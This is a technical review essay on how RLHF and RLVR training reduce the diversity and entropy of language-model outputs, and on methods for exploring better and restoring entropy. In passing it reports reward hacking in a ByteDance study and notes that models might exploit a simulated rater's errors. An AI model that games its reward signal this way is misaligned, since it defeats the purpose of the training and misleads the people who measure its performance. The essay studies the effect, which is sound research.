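In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train two ByteDance models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. The entropy of the models' responses fell continuously, which the researchers call a critical limit on how far RLHF can scale. Adding five million prompts to the original one million brought no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

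The RLHF model did only about as well as the best of five samples from the SFT model. Picking the best of five samples makes an answer at most five times as likely, so RLHF may have found few good answers that the SFT model hardly ever gave.

Other results in the same study suggest that reward hacking was a bigger problem than the apparent loss of variety. On tasks where software checked the answers, scores rose throughout training. Where a model compared each answer with a known correct one, scores rose until about step 2,800. Where the reward relied only on learned preferences, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. Creative writing and role-play were in this last group, and their responses had notably higher entropy than those for mathematics and code. Stories naturally vary more than proofs, so the entropy levels aren't strictly comparable, but a shortage of entropy can't easily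 explain why the tasks with the most entropy stopped improving first.

To remedy this, the researchers changed the prompts. They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, because high scores often came from reward hacking, and they trained on code and mathematics first. On the harder of two test sets, the larger model's overall score rose from 34.0 to 35.4. The biggest gain was in science and mathematics, from 28.0 to 31.9, even though entropy on mathematics and code fell further than it did with ordinary training. On creative tasks, entropy was higher than with ordinary training.

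### Choosing which answers to compare

If RLHF wastes comparisons on answers that are too alike, choosing the pairs more carefully should help. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 answers, and an algorithm picked two for comparison. A much larger reward model, trained on human judgements, was used in place of human raters.

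The reward model in training had ten small output networks, and disagreement among them served as a measure of uncertainty. The researchers compared four ways to choose a pair:

- Passive exploration takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the ten networks disagree most about which answer would win.
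- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten networks at random and takes its favourite answer, then repeats this until it has a different second answer.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting answers that earlier feedback had shown to be poor. Li and Yan found a similar weakness in some optimistic algorithms.

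Tracking uncertainty helped on one prompt, where the simulated rater preferred one of two answers 57.5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration settled on the other answer and never corrected the mistake. Double Thompson sampling also favoured the wrong answer at times, but its range of uncertainty still included the possibility that the other was better, and further comparisons corrected the estimate.

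The language model stayed fixed in this experiment, and the final system drew 100 answers and returned the one with the highest predicted reward. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) instead trained the language model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, as the comparisons arrived. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the algorithm again used the infomax rule, choosing the pair whose result was most uncertain as measured by 100 small networks. The rule may work better when the language model keeps improving, because fewer of the candidate answers are then poor.

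With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain comes from sampling the updated model, since offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the starting model. Online training without the infomax rule also did much better than offline RLHF. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration, including XPO, reported gains of 2 to 5 times on a narrower range of prompts.

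They also predict that one million comparisons would match a billion under offline RLHF. This prediction extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times the most data they tested, so it is much less certain than the tenfold gain. Both studies used simulated raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and used the same simulators to measure the final win rates. Human raters might be less consistent, and a model might win partly by exploiting the simulator's errors.

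The selected pairs show that useful variety means different judgements, not just different wording. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two would reveal almost nothing about which judgement is better, because they differ only in wording.

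Better selection can't create answers that the model doesn't write. If a model recommends the guitar 1% of the time and the piano otherwise, about 2% of random pairs contain both instruments, but 63% of sets of 100 answers do. Selection could then greatly increase the number of useful comparisons. If the model recommends the guitar only 0.01% of the time, 1% of sets of 100 contain both.

Asghari and colleagues also generated answers differently in training and in the final test. During training, the model drew each token from its five most likely options, which made the answers varied enough to compare. In the final test, it always took the most likely token, so it gave one fixed answer per prompt. The model could therefore benefit from exploration without giving users varied answers. Neither study compared starting models with different levels of diversity, so while the results show that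 better exploration reduces the feedback needed, they don't show how much more feedback is needed when diversity is lost.

### The trade between entropy and accuracy in RLVR

RLVR rewards correct answers rather than answers that people prefer, so its results apply to preference tuning only by analogy. For example, raters' taste for familiar text does not affect RLVR's rewards. But both methods train the model on its own samples.

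Diversity falls under RLVR too. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems. Using the same three kinds of measure as Kirk and colleagues, they found that per-input diversity in wording, logic and meaning fell steadily under both GRPO and DAPO, a related algorithm designed to encourage exploration.

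They also counted three-token sequences that appeared in at least half of the answers to a problem. Between training steps 50 and 200, the number of these sequences in the answers' logical and algebraic steps rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on problems outside the training data. The narrowing therefore wasn't limited to training problems, which could make exploration harder on new tasks.

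Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe the relationship between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with a formula:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of $b-a$ at $H=0$. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1, for example, accuracy is 32.5% at an entropy of 0.3 and can't exceed 50%. Cui and colleagues conclude that models improve by using up entropy and stop improving when it runs out.

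According to a June 2025 summary on Leon Ericsson's website, the paper's experiments covered eleven open models from four families and three reinforcement learning algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. With a starting entropy of 0.3, the formula also gives 76% of the possible gain for that fall. A straight line would give 73%, so these figures only weakly support the exponential shape.

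The fit is good evidence that low entropy accompanies stalled learning, but it doesn't show whether either causes the other. Entropy falls and performance rises quickly at first, then both level off. Any two quantities that behave like this trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, even if something else drives both.

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. A model gives each possible token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

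$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z_v\big)$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the tokens with higher probability also get larger increases in their logits. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Raising the common token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.500 to 0.478, and raising the rare token's logit by the same amount increases it to 0.522. Successful common tokens therefore reduce entropy, and successful rare ones increase it.

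The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so the tokens the model already favoured usually had higher advantages. Some of the fall in entropy therefore reflects learning, because the model becomes more confident in choices that are usually right.

### Evidence on whether low entropy causes the stall

Learning must slow once entropy falls low enough. For a sampled token with probability $p$ and advantage $A$, the basic policy-gradient update to the token's logit is proportional to $A(1-p)$. The factor $1-p$ is 0.4 when $p$ is 0.6, but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a more general result, that entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. A model with almost no entropy can hardly learn from its own samples, but we can infer little from this about a model that has lost only half of its entropy.

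Experiments at intermediate levels are harder to interpret. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that faster entropy collapse generally went with worse test performance. Making more updates from each batch of samples sped up the collapse and usually lowered scores. But Skywork's researchers attribute the lower scores to training on samples from an outdated version of the model. This could have reduced both entropy and accuracy, in which case the low entropy would not have caused the lower scores.

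Skywork's direct attempts to control entropy are better evidence of a causal link. Test performance improved when the developers either adjusted an entropy bonus during training or raised the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. The second change, called clip-higher, is also part of DAPO. With the usual limit of 20%, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from 0.01 to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. A higher limit gives rare tokens more room to grow. However, the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its weight and to the training data, so adding entropy didn't reliably help.

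Other experiments improved reasoning by deliberately lowering entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative entropy as the entire reward, so the model receives a higher reward when it is more confident, and training doesn't use the correct answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites another study in which minimising entropy improved performance, and leaves open whether the two are directly causally related.

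These results are consistent with the formula from Cui and colleagues, in which accuracy rises as entropy falls. They also show that lower entropy doesn't always harm a model. A model whose most likely answers are mostly correct gains accuracy by becoming more confident in them. The harm may appear only later, when training requires an answer that the model no longer gives.

### Why more attempts can favour the base model

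Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, can show this loss. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and after training it has a 70% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is far better for someone who asks for only one answer to each problem. But further reinforcement learning on it would get no successful samples on 40% of the problems, while the base model would solve each problem some of the time.

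Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

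With hundreds of attempts, a model may get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on these problems. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass all the tests.

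They conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence that base models match trained models at large $k$. One supporting test, of whether the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, used only two problems. Making a solution more common is also a real improvement even if the solution isn't new, because one that a base model writes once in a thousand attempts is useless to most people.

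Yue and colleagues also increased the number of samples per problem during training from 8 to 32, which raises the chance of finding a solution that has a 1% probability per sample from 8% to 28%. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Adding a KL term with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the theoretical optimum with the penalty keeps correct answers in their original proportions. However, Shah and colleagues showed that a KL term in the training loss doesn't give the gradient of the stated objective.

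By contrast, a Qwen model given supervised training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. The small model could learn to solve more problems when a teacher supplied solutions it would rarely have found itself. This suggests that the RLVR models were limited by too little exploration, although the teacher's solutions also contained far more information than a reward for a correct answer.

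But SFT can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, as Dang, Baek and colleagues found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*. Yue and colleagues cite the paper for a decline in pass@k after RLVR as well. The SFT checkpoint with the best pass@1 may therefore be a poor starting point for exploration. The two SFT results are compatible because SFT's effect depends on the data. New solutions from a strong teacher can add to a model's abilities, while more training on a few familiar solutions can make it repeat them.

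*ProRL* (2025), cited in *Poly-EPO* (2026), claims the opposite in its title, that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Both positions can be right, because Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake its base model.

To show that training has created a new ability, researchers would need problems that the base model can't solve, and these are hard to identify. A base model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If the model solves the problem after training, it may have gained a new ability, or training may have made a very rare one common. The distinction matters less for exploration, since either result would mean that training can reach answers that ordinary sampling would almost never find.

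### Attempts to restore entropy

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to restore entropy. Yue and colleagues raised it for a trained model until its outputs had as much entropy as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the trained model must have spread its probability over less useful alternatives. Because they changed only how they sampled a finished model, the test doesn't show what higher entropy would do during training.

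Cui and colleagues tried to prevent entropy from falling. Their two methods limit updates for the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, which reduce entropy most. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the software used in the experiments, gives scores for Qwen2.5 models. The averages cover seven problem sets. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 difficult competition problems, and MATH-500 is an easier set.

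| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov's average over the seven scores was higher than GRPO's by 2.0 points for the smaller model and 6.4 points for the larger one. The published averages differ slightly from the plain means of the scores, but both give the same leads. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as the level at which GRPO's entropy stopped falling.

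KL-Cov therefore had both higher entropy and higher performance. This is impossible under the formula if $a$ and $b$ stay the same, so the method must have changed them. The ceiling of $b-a$ applies to training without entropy control and does not limit what the model can learn.

These results are the best evidence here that protecting entropy can help, but the methods also change which tokens the model learns from, so some of the gain could come from more stable updates. Clip-higher, another way to keep entropy up, raised the larger model's AIME score by almost as much as KL-Cov did but lowered its MATH-500 score by 7 points. The choice of method therefore seems to matter, as well as the amount of entropy it preserves.

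*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports a similar problem. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy remained but accuracy fluctuated without steady progress. The paper concludes that "entropy alone is insufficient". In a run with Clip-Cov, the model did well early on, but its responses later became much shorter. Clip-Cov slowed some kinds of collapse but did not prevent all of them.

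Another approach is to keep the model close to its original range of answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, replaced the usual reverse KL penalty in RLVR with either forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, both pass@1 and pass@k improved, and the models lost less of their ability on other tasks.

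This seems to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed that switching to forward KL doesn't by itself produce a broad target. The difference may come from which model supplies the samples. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 10% in the initial model but only 0.01% in the current one. Sixteen samples from the current model have a 0.16% chance of including it, so a reverse KL penalty estimated from them will rarely correct the drop. Li, Zhou and colleagues estimate their penalty from the initial model's samples, and sixteen of those have an 81% chance of including the answer. Forward KL can then keep raising the answer's probability even after the current model has stopped producing it. That would help the model approach its target, whether or not the target is broader.

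This would also explain why restoring entropy and restoring coverage can have different effects. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more common, including the bad ones. Samples from the initial model bring back particular answers the model used to give, which helps more if those answers are good. Neither method can supply a solution the initial model never had.

### Starting from models that differ only in diversity

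A more direct test would start reinforcement learning from two checkpoints with equal quality but different diversity, and train both in the same way. If the more diverse checkpoint improved more across several runs, its diversity would be the likely reason. The experiments above instead change the training algorithm, compare different stages of one run, or choose better samples from the same model.

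Suitable pairs of models already exist. Li, Chen and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and another with ordinary cross-entropy. The two had almost the same code quality, but the GEM version had a higher pass@100. Researchers could train both with RLVR and add a third run that samples the cross-entropy model at a higher temperature. If the GEM model still did better than both other runs after training, the particular answers that GEM preserved would matter more than entropy itself. If the higher temperature closed the gap, the main problem would have been the lost entropy, which is easy to restore.

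Karouzos and colleagues' DPO and GRPO models for summarising news would suit an experiment on preference tuning, because they had similar win rates but very different diversity. Each model could be trained further on raters' comparisons of new pairs of its summaries, to see how many comparisons it takes to reach the same higher win rate. The ratio of the two counts would directly estimate how much extra human feedback the loss of diversity requires.
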